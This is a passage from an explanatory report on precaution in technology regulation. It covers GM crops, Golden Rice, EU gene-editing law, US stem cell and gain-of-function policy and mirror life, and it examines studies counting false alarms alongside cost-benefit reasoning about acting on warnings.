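Relocation probably accounts for most of the European decline in insect-resistant and herbicide-tolerant crops. Farmers worldwide planted about 59 million hectares of GM crops in 2002 and 206 million in 2023. *Impacts of the EU GMO regulatory framework for plant genome editing* reports that GM varieties made up 94.5 per cent of soybeans, maize and canola in the United States by 2017. The EU grew only 136,000 hectares of GM crops in 2016, while importing tens of millions of tonnes. European farmers lost access to the technology, but European caution did not obviously slow its spread elsewhere.

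Fewer companies were waiting to take up smaller crops and more experimental uses, such as plants that make medicines. Lheureux and Menrad found that 11 per cent of European laboratory projects on GM plants were aimed at health-related compounds, but only 16 field trials of such plants took place in the EU between 1991 and 2001. American regulators issued 198 permits or acknowledgements for such trials over roughly the same period. Some European laboratories therefore had ideas that never reached field trials. Most of the American trials took place between 1999 and 2002, when European approvals had already stopped, so the halt may explain part of the gap. It is unknown whether any of the European ideas would have become a useful medicine.

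### Golden Rice

*The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (2014), by Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman, estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million life-years over the previous decade because approval of the vitamin-enriched rice was delayed. A child who dies at five loses dozens of life-years, so the estimate implies far fewer than 1.4 million deaths, but the loss is still enormous. The laureates who accused Greenpeace in 2016 did not cite this estimate.

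Wesseler and Zilberman treated approval as a decision a government can postpone while waiting for more information. Waiting makes sense only if the government believes the costs of approval outweigh the health benefits it gives up by waiting. They calculated from the size of those benefits that India must have perceived costs of at least $199 million a year, and they took this figure as a measure of the opposition's power.

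In their calculation, Wesseler and Zilberman assumed that Golden Rice was available for India to approve from early 2000, the year its inventors published their first version. That version contained less than 2 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram of rice, too little to do much good. A version with up to 37 micrograms followed in 2005, and breeders then had to cross it into varieties that farmers would want to grow.

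Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover argued in *Disembedding grain* (2017) that this breeding work, not activism, held up the rice in the Philippines. It yielded less than local varieties in trials there. Protesters destroyed one test plot in 2013, but Stone and Glover saw little sign that this delayed approval. Later evidence supported them. The developers replaced the line they had been testing, and in 2017 Indian breeders reported that the DNA inserted in the abandoned line had disrupted one of the plant's own genes, leaving it stunted and low-yielding.

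Regulation may still have been partly to blame for the technical failure. Because regulators approve each insertion of DNA separately, developers had to commit to one line early and repeat much of the testing when it failed. The science writer Ed Regis, in *Golden Rice* (2019), blamed rules of this kind for most of the delay and thought Greenpeace's direct influence was much smaller. His complaint is more plausible than the laureates' accusation, though it doesn't show how many years lighter rules would have saved. The figure of 1.4 million life-years is best read as an estimate of how much a finished rice could have benefited India, not of the harm caused by the opposition.

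In July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve Golden Rice for commercial growing. In April 2024 the country's Court of Appeals revoked the permit, in a case brought by a farmers' network, Greenpeace and others. The judges cited scientific uncertainty about the rice's effects and barred planting until it was proven safe and shown to meet the legal requirements. Farmers were already growing the approved rice by then, so it is fair to hold opponents responsible for this delay, whatever caused the earlier ones.

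### Gene editing

Gene editing let researchers change a plant's own DNA at a chosen point, often without adding anything from another species. The EU's main law on GM crops dates from 2001, before the most important gene-editing methods existed. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law covered gene-edited crops. The same law exempts older methods that use radiation or chemicals to mutate a plant's DNA at random, because breeders had used them for decades without trouble. A breeder could therefore sell a plant with thousands of unknown mutations more easily than one with a single planned change.

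The judges were interpreting the wording of the directive. They considered that the new methods might carry risks like those of older genetic modification, but they were not responding to new evidence of harm. The ruling therefore shows more clearly than the 1998 halt how the way a rule is written can cause delay. The Commission concluded in April 2021 that applying the old rules to edited crops would hinder innovation, and it proposed a new law in July 2023.

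Parliament and the member states adopted that law on 17 June 2026. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) describes the law's two categories of edited plants. Plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced will count as conventional once officials have verified them. Those with more extensive changes will stay under the existing GM rules, including risk assessment and authorisation. According to the European Commission, the law came into force on 16 July 2026 but will not apply until 17 July 2028, and until then all edited plants remain under the old rules. On 31 August 2026 the Commission asked for evidence to help it write the detailed procedures, which it is supposed to adopt by the 2028 date. The fix will therefore take effect ten years after the court identified the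 problem in 2018.

The law also offers no route for edited farm animals or microbes, as *Update on gene editing in agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) points out. Opponents think the law is too permissive, and a statement carried in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) accused Parliament of failing to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. Some opponents have adopted the argument about innovation made by critics of European caution. A report for the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament predicted that looser rules combined with patents would let a few large companies control seeds, so that innovation would "decline in speed and variety". That worry is reasonable after the mergers of the 1990s, and the new law allows patents on edited plants, with some safeguards for farmers' access.

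At Parliament's request, plants edited to tolerate weedkillers or make their own insecticide cannot enter the lighter category, however small the change to their DNA. This exclusion depends on what a plant is for rather than how it was made, which is close to what Miller had asked for, though he would object that it singles out particular products for suspicion. It also covers the traits linked to resistant weeds and insects, the problem that the earlier warnings came closest to getting right.

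## What do the disputes over stem cells, pathogen research and mirror life add?

The American limit on funding for embryonic stem cell research is easier to study than the European halt on GM crops. It began on a known date and applied to one field, so researchers could compare that field with a similar one.

### Embryonic stem cells

In 1998 James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any of the body's 200 or more cell types. Obtaining them meant destroying human embryos, which many religious and political groups thought wrong. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush announced a compromise that allowed federal money to pay for research on existing cell lines, but not on any created later. The policy did not restrict money from states, companies or private donors.

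Since the objection was moral, no experiment could show that it was a false alarm. Opponents of the limit argued that it would hold back American science and let other countries take the lead. Fred Gage, who studied stem cells at the Salk Institute in California, said in The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* that he was limiting his "effort in this field". Working with private money meant raising it and equipping a separate laboratory.

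Some of the worry about foreign competition rested on a fraud. The South Korean scientist Hwang Woo-suk falsely claimed to have made stem cells matched to individual patients (Moon and Cho, 2014, *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*), and American scientists took his announcement as a sign that their own rules were too strict.

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how the limit affected American research. They compared embryonic stem cell research with work on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes that also took off in the United States in 1998 and that the policy did not restrict. They picked 16 important early papers on embryonic stem cells and 51 on RNA interference, and counted how often American and foreign scientists cited each group up to 2007. If Americans fell behind in following up the stem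 cell papers but not the others, the policy was a likely cause.

American stem cell research did fall behind after 2001, with output 35 to 40 per cent below the expected level. The shortfall was nearly 59 per cent in 2002 and 2003 and 29 per cent over the next four years, and by 2007 it was no longer statistically detectable.

Much of the recovery came from scientists who found ways around the limit. The top 25 research universities recovered almost completely, while other American institutions did not. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004, had about $50 million from donors by 2006, and kept the work physically separate from anything federally funded. The number of papers Americans wrote with foreign partners dropped in 2001 but held up afterwards. Several states also promised money, but New Jersey, the first to award research grants, did so only in December 2005, when the recovery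 was already under way.

The limit itself cannot explain the whole shortfall. American output was already 51 per cent below expectations in 2001, although Bush announced the limit only that August and research takes six months to a year to reach print. Furman and colleagues think uncertainty after the 2000 election discouraged researchers, since the new administration had frozen grant applications while it decided what to do. The shortfall also depends on the comparison field. When they used other kinds of stem cell research instead, a clear shortfall appeared only in 2002 and 2003. They distrusted this comparison because scientists could easily switch between the two fields, but switching should have made the gap look larger.

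In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (2015), Vakili, McGahan and colleagues concluded that the policy had no significant effect overall. They counted 1,847 papers on embryonic stem cells published up to 2010. Americans contributed 34 per cent of them, the same as their share of papers on RNA interference. This conflicts with the earlier study less than it seems to, because scientists published only 42 papers on embryonic stem cells in the first five years, and even a severe slump in that period would barely show in a total for the decade.

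Countries with stricter rules did much worse. According to Vakili and colleagues, ten countries with tight restrictions, including Germany, France and Japan, produced 28 per cent of papers on other stem cells but only 11 per cent of those on embryonic ones. Public attitudes in those countries may explain part of this gap, but the gap suggests that scientists find a legal restriction much harder to get around than the loss of one funder. The claim that others would go ahead was also partly right, because researchers in China, India and Brazil told an interviewer that American reluctance had given them an opportunity.

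President Barack Obama lifted the limit in March 2009. Counts of papers show that the limit reduced American scientists' output for a few years, and that it affected those without rich universities or foreign partners more. These counts can't show whether it delayed any treatment.

### Research on dangerous pathogens

Some researchers give a virus or bacterium new abilities, such as spreading more easily, to learn how natural strains might become more dangerous. This work, usually called gain-of-function research, became notorious in 2012, when two teams reported that they had modified H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets. According to The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*, the reaction led to a year-long moratorium on H5N1 research.

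In July 2014, after mishaps with anthrax, smallpox and bird flu at federal laboratories, the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch brought together 18 scientists and public health experts. Most were laboratory scientists and epidemiologists, according to *Experts call for risk-benefit talks on lab-modified pathogens*, a news report from CIDRAP at the University of Minnesota. In its founding statement, the Cambridge Working Group (2014) warned that American laboratories were having incidents with regulated pathogens "over twice a week". The group wanted researchers to curtail work on creating potential pandemic germs until there was a credible assessment of the risks and benefits, and it suggested Asilomar as a model. Its figure covered incidents with any regulated pathogen, so it showed that good laboratories make mistakes, but not how likely a mistake was to start a pandemic.

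Within weeks other researchers formed Scientists for Science, which held that work on dangerous pathogens was essential and could be done safely. Paul Duprex, a microbiologist and one of its leaders, acknowledged in CIDRAP's *Scientists voice support for research on dangerous pathogens* that the Cambridge statement had helped prompt them to act, but said, "This is not about people fighting with each other."

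Each group still hinted that the other was misleading people. Scientists for Science promised the public accurate information and "open and unbiased discourse", which implied that the public had been getting inaccurate or biased accounts. In a comment collected by the NIH (2014), a founding member of the Cambridge group praised Lipsitch and his colleagues for informing people about "the true risks". These hints were far gentler than the talk of kooks and hysterics in 1977, and at least one microbiologist signed both groups' statements.

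On 17 October 2014 the U.S. Government (2014) paused funding for selected gain-of-function research on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. Leaders of both groups accepted the decision. Duprex told ScienceInsider, part of the journal *Science*'s news site, that there was "precedent" for a pause, and Lipsitch said that both sides had asked for this kind of deliberation. The pause initially stopped 21 projects, and the NIH allowed about half of them to resume before the pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a new system of review. With so few projects, a comparison like the one for stem cells would show very little, although three years is a long time for a laboratory to wait for a decision.

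Popular Science's *U.S. To Stop Funding Superviruses, For Now* raised the familiar objection that researchers in other countries would go ahead, since a Dutch team had done one of the most famous experiments. But the NIH had helped pay for the Dutch work, so an American pause could also affect foreign laboratories that relied on American money.

Covid-19 made the dispute much more political. Some people suspected the virus came from a laboratory in Wuhan, where American grants had supported work on related bat viruses, while others thought the evidence pointed to an animal source. In May 2024 the White House extended special review to more experiments, though Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) describes the new rules as narrower than an earlier proposal. A year later President Donald Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function"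 research and write a stricter policy.

The suspension seems to have covered much more than research on potential pandemics. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on American scientists' reactions, reports that 40 projects were suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the others were antibody studies not directly connected to making a germ more dangerous.

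The replacement policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out in July 2026. It bars agencies from funding work likely to produce any of seven outcomes, such as making a germ spread more easily or resist treatment, if the work "could result in significant negative societal consequences". An independent board will review borderline projects and should normally give its recommendation within 90 days. Researchers who fail to recognise and report prohibited work can lose their federal life sciences funding for up to five years. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition on such research. The policy covers only federal money, and stopping privately funded work would take a new law.

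The American Society for Microbiology responded with Wildavsky's argument that avoiding one risk creates others. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the society's strategy chief, Allen Segal, said the government should invest in safer laboratories "rather than taking the risk of prohibiting research" that helps detect and treat disease. The society represents people whose grants are at stake, but the tuberculosis suspensions suggest its complaint has some basis.

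Lipsitch's criticism is harder to attribute to self-interest, because he has spent more than a decade asking for tighter controls. He had cautiously supported Trump's order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, but he said in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that agencies could apply the new policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". The policy's wording supports his view, because scientists have to predict whether a result could have serious consequences for society and may be punished for guessing wrong. The 1976 gene-splicing guidelines, by contrast, specified the precautions for each kind of experiment. Agencies have until January 2027 to explain how they will apply the policy, and the 2025 suspensions continue until they do and the review board is running.

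### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins and DNA from only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) puts the possibility ten to thirty years away.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could be catastrophic (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, 2024). Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to stop a mirror bacterium. The predators and viruses that keep ordinary bacteria in check might fail too. The scientists concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that they would be safe, and that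 funders should not support attempts. Two of the signatories wrote in *Think Global Health* that some of the group had spent years working towards the technology.

The most common objection is that restrictions would be premature. Mirror bacteria may be thirty years off, and the case for a ban rests on inference because there are none to study. Sceptics can reasonably ask, for instance, whether a mirror bacterium would find enough to eat, since its molecules would be mirror images of those in natural organisms. The signatories think it could, because some nutrients are identical to their mirror images.

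Building a mirror bacterium to find out whether it is dangerous would mean taking the risk that scientists have warned about. The gene-splicing rules had also made the danger of that research harder to measure, but the problem is worse with mirror life. Researchers can still test parts of the argument, such as how immune cells respond to individual mirror molecules, which can't multiply.

*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes John Glass, a synthetic biologist who signed the warning, as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" mirror life is a very bad idea, then explains why prevention is proving difficult. Mirror molecules may make good medicines and help biologists understand how life works, so scientists who agree that nobody should build a mirror cell can still disagree about which earlier steps to restrict. The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working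 Group* is trying to write rules that would protect the useful research.

Official bodies have mostly sided with the warning. In 2025, UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror cells. The American policy of July 2026, in a one-sentence footnote, counts creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, so the US government, one of the world's largest funders of biology, will not pay for it. But no government has yet passed a law against the research, and a privately funded laboratory in the United States could still legally attempt it.

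*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) advises the United States to commit to not developing mirror life "even if other actors are suspected of pursuing it". This advice rejects the argument that restraint is pointless when others may go ahead. That makes sense here because having mirror bacteria would not protect a country from someone else's.

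### Why was there so little hostility?

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that, by most accounts, mirror bacteria offer no substantial benefits. The main practical use scientists had in mind was manufacturing mirror-image drugs, which chemists can make in other ways. Critics of precaution therefore have little basis for arguing that restricting this work would hold back innovation.

But the absence of a product isn't a sufficient explanation. Nobody was selling gene-splicing products in 1974 or embryonic stem cell treatments in 2001. The scientists who defended gain-of-function research in 2014 were protecting experiments they were already doing or about to start, and what they hoped those experiments might lead to, rather than a product. By contrast, a ban on mirror bacteria would interrupt almost nobody's work this year.

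Few scientists had worked toward creating mirror bacteria, and the Carnegie Endowment notes that several of them now oppose doing so. Their change of mind is the best evidence that the argument itself was persuasive. They gave up an ambitious project of their own, so it is hard to accuse them of ignorance or of trying to hold back rivals. The inventors of gene splicing also held back, but they asked for a pause in work they expected to resume, and some of them soon regretted it.

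The signatories also prepared their case better. The 1974 call for a moratorium was a short letter, whereas Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* notes that a lengthy technical report accompanied the mirror life article. They arranged meetings in Paris, Manchester and Singapore where other scientists could examine their case. They also asked for little, seeking to prevent the creation of one kind of organism and leave most research on mirror molecules alone.

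The mirror life debate may not stay calm if it is calm only because few people have anything to lose. Restrictions on the tools that could lead to a mirror cell would affect researchers who make mirror molecules for medicine, and they would have the same reasons to object that virologists had in 2014. In *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) already advise governments to prepare for objections and misperceptions.

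## How often have alarms about technology been false?

People judging a new warning, such as the one about mirror life, want to know how often earlier warnings were wrong. Of two studies that tried to count false alarms, one confirmed only four among 88 suspected cases, and the other judged 13 of 31 alarms to be false. The results differ mostly because the researchers counted different things, and neither figure shows whether a government should act.

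### The 88 suspects

The European Environment Agency's 2001 casebook covered only neglected risks, or false negatives. Its editors had invited industry to submit cases of unnecessary precaution, but no suitable ones emerged. To find such cases for *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and interviewed people in universities, companies, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them from a handful of books, including one by Aaron Wildavsky. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the Agency's second casebook (2013), gives the full list.

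The researchers counted a case as a regulatory false positive only if it met two conditions. First, regulators must have suspected a risk and acted against it. Bans, restrictions and warning labels count, but a decision to study the risk further does not. Second, later evidence must give at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. The phrase comes from a scale used by the UN's climate panel, where it means 67 to 95 per cent. The researchers relied on reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization where they could, then on national reviews, then on journal articles. When expert bodies disagreed, the researchers usually rejected the claim that the alarm was false.

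| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Risk defined too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| One risk traded for another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Regulatory false positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The nitrites case shows what the researchers meant by a trade-off. Nitrites in bacon prevent botulism, but in the 1970s scientists found that they can form carcinogens in the body. American regulators decided against a ban because no single substitute could fully replace them. In 1978 they made producers use less nitrite and add a form of vitamin C, which blocks the harmful reaction. Critics later listed the nitrite concern among the great unfounded health scares, although it had a scientific basis and led only to mild rules.

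### The four that were confirmed

Two of the four confirmed false positives were not alarms about technology. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected southern corn leaf blight, a plant disease, to destroy much of the harvest as it had the year before. The blight returned but did far less damage, probably because the weather had changed.

The other was swine flu. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain that resembled the 1918 flu, and one of them died. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. Ralph Nader's Health Research Group, a consumer organisation, accused everyone of being overly alarmist, though it usually asked for more protection. A British team had given the virus to six volunteers, and only four developed symptoms, all minor. The epidemic never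 came, but about 40 million Americans had received the vaccine by the time officials suspended the programme over reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they knew of 107 cases and six deaths, and the disease was several times more common among vaccinated people.

In 1977 the United States required a warning label on saccharin, an artificial sweetener, because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later found that the mechanism behind the cancer in rats does not seem to operate in people.

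Food irradiation, which uses radiation to kill germs and pests, is the only one of the four cases in which regulators held back a new technology. The US Food and Drug Administration withdrew permission for irradiated canned bacon in 1968, after studies in which animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving young. It then approved little until the 1980s. A World Health Organization review in 1981 found irradiated food safe to eat. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that irradiating a tenth of the country's poultry would save up to $50 million a year. As with GM food in Europe, though, many observers blame reluctant shoppers more than regulators for companies' limited use of the process.

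Hansen and Tickner argue that regulators could hardly have known better in most of these cases, and that even the mistakes led to innovation. The swine flu programme, for instance, left behind a national disease surveillance system and prompted research on Guillain-Barré syndrome. Their first point is reasonable, but the second proves little, since people learn something from most expensive mistakes and nobody has worked out what the same money would have achieved elsewhere.

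### Where biotechnology stands on the list

Three of the 88 cases come from biotechnology: genetically modified organisms in general, the effect of insect-resistant maize on monarch butterflies, and a growth hormone, made by engineered bacteria, that farmers inject into dairy cows. The researchers classed all three as undecided. They had listed GM organisms because of an essay co-written by Henry Miller, the critic who mocked opponents of GM crops.

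The Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of precaution, attacked these verdicts in an article carried by Cambridge Network. It called the one on GM crops a "knee-jerk reaction of environmental activists" and wrongly claimed that the researchers had described the MMR scare as unsettled. The group had a point about the butterflies, because field studies had largely settled that question by 2001. The problem with the GM crops entry is that it combines health warnings, which now look like false alarms, with warnings about resistant weeds and insects, which proved right.

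The list also omits gene splicing, which may be the best candidate for a false alarm in the history of biotechnology. The NIH restricted it in 1976, and specialists soon came to think that the K-12 laboratory strain was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. The case comes close to meeting both parts of the definition.

### Testing the count

Critics of precaution and others had put forward all 88 cases as false alarms, so four in 88 does not mean that under 5 per cent of all alarms are false. The count is better evidence about the people who make the charge of alarmism than about the people who give warnings. It reflects badly on the accusers, because the real risks on the list include damage to the ozone layer, global warming, and lung cancer from second-hand smoke.

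The share of false alarms changes considerably when the unsettled cases are left out. If only the 28 real risks and the four false positives count, four alarms in 32 were false, or one in eight. Even this figure is rough, because the researchers counted real risks whether or not regulators had acted on them.

The definition also excludes alarms that did damage without leading to regulation. In 1998 a small study suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. Health agencies went on recommending the vaccine and large studies found no link, but many British parents had already refused it for their children. At least one of the 11 unregulated alarms was true, because it concerned the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women. Counting all 11 as false would therefore give too high a total, 15 in 43, or 35 per cent.

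The researchers also made it harder to classify an alarm as false than as true. It is difficult to prove that something is harmless, and when they wrote, the international agency that classifies carcinogens had placed only one substance in its category for things that probably do not cause cancer. The category for risks defined too narrowly has a different problem. Critics had argued that fear of accidents and radiation leaks needlessly stopped the building of American nuclear plants. Hansen and Tickner answered partly by pointing to radioactive waste and high costs. They were right that orders for new plants had fallen before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, partly for financial reasons. But their own definition depends on whether an activity posed the risk that regulators originally suspected, so a different risk should not prevent an alarm from counting as false.

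In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) called the attempt to test precaution against its record an excellent idea but objected to how the researchers identified real risks. For example, they had treated regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values and uncertain statistical associations as proven causes. They had taken the assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that fears about dioxin were justified. Cox argued that such criteria could make even a nonexistent risk look real, which might explain why the researchers found so few false positives.

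The researchers published a reply in the same journal, and the 2013 chapter returns to the issue. It acknowledges that other people might classify some cases differently and notes that anyone can repeat the method, but it expresses confidence in the main result because so many cases were examined. A large number of cases reduces the effect of chance, but it does not correct for biased criteria. Some of the verdicts are odd, such as counting monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that American regulators regard as generally safe, as a real risk. Still, few scientists would dispute that acid rain and second-hand smoke were real risks. If half of the 28 real risks were reclassified as unsettled, the false share would rise from one in eight to four in 18, or 22 per cent. Cox's criticism could therefore change the figure considerably without showing that most alarms were false.

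Two of the conclusions go further than the evidence. Hansen and Tickner say that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives, but they did not count false negatives comparably. Hansen and colleagues also conclude that worry about false positives is no reasonable argument against applying the precautionary principle in future, but the chapter describes regulators as slow to act and wary of lawsuits from industry, which would keep false positives rare. Under a stronger precautionary rule, regulators would act on weaker evidence, and more of their actions would presumably turn out to be unnecessary.

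### Mazur's higher figure

In a 2004 book, the sociologist Allan Mazur re-examined 31 health warnings dating from 1948 to 1971, old enough for scientists to have learned much more about the hazards. He drew them from Edward Lawless's 1977 collection of public controversies over technology, which had not been selected for false warnings. Resources for the Future's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* (2004) mentions thalidomide, asbestos, DDT and oral contraceptives among the examples. According to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review in the book publisher's magazine, *Resources*, 18 of the warnings proved valid and 13 did not, a false-alarm rate of 42 per cent.

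A list of suspected false alarms should contain a larger share of false ones than a general collection of controversies. These two studies show the reverse, which suggests that their standards differ more than their samples do. Mazur asked whether a warning was valid, regardless of whether regulators acted, and gave a verdict on every case. For example, the review describes the 1959 alarm over cranberries contaminated with a weedkiller as false, but Hansen and Tickner list it as unsettled.

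Mazur's figure is probably the better guide to how often a public alarm about technology is mistaken. However, it comes from only 31 cases, all of which became controversies, so it excludes warnings that a company or regulator dealt with quietly and warnings that everybody ignored.

The book also examined which features could have distinguished true warnings from false ones at the start. The clearest was the source. Warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution proved true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen groups. Warnings were also more likely to be true if they appeared on their own than if the news was already full of other health threats. Hyped warnings were true about as often as the rest. This counts against a common form of the charge of alarmism, because a shrill tone is poor evidence about the danger.

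These patterns describe the cases they came from, and nobody should expect them to work as well on new ones. Rachel Carson, whose *Silent Spring* warned about DDT in 1962, was a writer with some scientific training who did not work at a research institution, and she published soon after the cranberry and thalidomide scares. By both tests her warning should have looked doubtful, yet DDT did harm wildlife. The 1974 warning about gene splicing is hard to classify because it came from eminent scientists at recognised institutions but concerned experiments that nobody had done, so it did not report research results.

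### What a mistake costs

Hospital emergency departments accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one can kill, while criminal courts let some guilty people go free in order to convict fewer innocent ones. To decide how cautious to be, both have to consider how much harm each kind of mistake does, as well as how many mistakes they make. The philosopher Heather Douglas drew this contrast, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) applies it to new technologies. Price argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

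A simple example shows how this works. Suppose a safety measure costs 2, the harm it guards against would cost 100, and the measure would cut that harm in half. If the warning is true, acting saves 50. If *p* is the probability that the warning is true, the expected saving is 50 × *p*, and acting pays when

50 × *p* > 2, or *p* > 0.04.

Suppose that acting on a warning costs 2 and, if the warning is true, prevents a loss of 50. Acting is worthwhile if the chance of harm is above 4 per cent. If regulators face 20 such warnings and 19 are false, acting on all of them costs 40 and saves 50. Society comes out 10 ahead, although someone who counted only the mistakes would see a failure rate of 95 per cent.

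Acting can also be a mistake when most warnings are true. If nine warnings in ten are true but the measure costs 60, the expected saving is only 45, so society loses by acting. The past rate of false alarms still gives a starting estimate of *p* if the earlier warnings resemble the new one, but the calculation also depends on what the measure costs and how well it works.

President Ford's decision to vaccinate Americans against swine flu in 1976 could have been sensible even though the alarm was false. The flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the United States about $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If vaccination had halved a similar loss, spending $135 million on it would have been worthwhile if the chance of a pandemic was above roughly 4 to 7 per cent. The final bill, including lawsuits, was nearer $225 million, which raises the range to about 6 to 12 per cent. Adjusting the earlier losses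 for inflation would lower both ranges. Experts in 1976 believed that a new flu strain had never appeared without causing a major epidemic, so they had reason to think the chance was higher.

But the calculation compares acting with only one alternative, doing nothing. One member of the government's vaccine committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. This would have avoided nearly all the cases of nerve disease. The committee never properly discussed the idea, although some members reportedly thought that distribution would take too long once people began to fall ill. The programme's critics have a stronger case on this point than when they argue that the epidemic never came.

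The calculation can also leave out harms from acting on a warning. A National Academies discussion of cautious risk assessment notes that caution protects people only if, among other conditions, controls do not take significant resources away from other problems and removing one hazard does not create a significant new one. The swine flu vaccine failed the second condition. Acting on false alarms may also reduce public trust. PrepareCenter's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), a briefing for people who issue disaster warnings, describes the long-standing worry that false alarms make people sceptical and so less likely to respond next time. Even a small loss of trust can reverse the answer. If it adds 1 to the cost of each measure in the example, acting on all 20 warnings costs 60 and still saves 50.

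False reassurance can also cause damaging distrust, as it did in Europe after officials wrongly told people not to worry about mad cow disease. *What are the core ideas behind the Precautionary Principle?* (Persson, 2016) lists several conditions that justify extra precaution, one of which is that missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. That has to be shown for each technology, and it is easier to show for an organism that spreads by itself than for a sweetener.

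### Could an invented catastrophe justify anything?

If a large enough harm can make up for a low probability, an advocate can win any argument by claiming a larger harm. Raise the harm in the example from 100 to 100 million, and the measure is worth taking even if the odds of harm are one in 25 million. Nobody can estimate such odds well enough to say that the risk from a strange new technology is lower than that. Philosophers call the extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary mugger who has no weapon but promises an enormous reward for the victim's wallet. The mugger can always name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet, however unlikely the promise is to be kept.

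Price calls this objection reasonable and replies that any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern. He was writing about AI, and thought the objection irrelevant there because people had put forward probabilities of disaster that were far from tiny. His reply gives a reason to dismiss the mugger, but it depends heavily on experts, who may disagree widely even about a machine they know well. After the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's engineers put the risk of catastrophic failure at about one in 100 launches, while managers had been aiming for one in 100,000.

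Defenders of precaution have suggested two other safeguards. Regulators could ignore any risk whose probability is below a fixed floor, or require a minimum of scientific evidence before acting on a warning. A floor stops the mugger, but it is arbitrary, and a company could stay under it by dividing one large risk into many small ones. An evidence requirement seems better, because someone inventing a catastrophe would find it hard to supply evidence such as a mechanism that other scientists can examine. The scientists who warned about mirror life described a mechanism in a long technical report. During the dispute over frost bacteria, Jeremy Rifkin predicted harm thousands of years in the future with nothing comparable to support it.

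If an advocate of a ban can imagine a technology ending civilisation, a critic can also imagine that the same technology would have saved it. Without evidence, neither story deserves more weight than the other, so an argument from invented harms supports a ban no more than it supports a subsidy.

Price's low bar applies to taking a risk seriously, which need not be expensive. A study that costs a thousandth as much as a ban can be worthwhile at a far lower probability of harm, as long as its results could change what people do next. For example, testing how immune cells respond to single mirror molecules is worth doing even for someone who thinks the danger of mirror bacteria very unlikely, but closing down all research on mirror molecules would need a much better reason.

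## Does the charge change what people say and believe?

Counts of false alarms leave out any warning that a scientist decided not to give for fear of ridicule. Some scientists seem to hold back for this reason, but the evidence comes mostly from interviews and anecdotes. Researchers have run better studies of how listeners react to false alarms and frightening messages, but many of these studies concern the weather, and none of the main ones tests how a charge of alarmism affects listeners.

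### The caddisfly study

Bt maize produces a toxin that kills caterpillars. The toxin might also harm caddisflies, because they are closely related to moths and butterflies and their larvae live in streams, where maize leaves and pollen can fall. In 2007 Emma Rosi-Marshall, Jennifer Tank and colleagues reported that maize debris was entering streams in northern Indiana. When they fed Bt maize to caddisflies in the laboratory, one species grew more slowly and another died more often.

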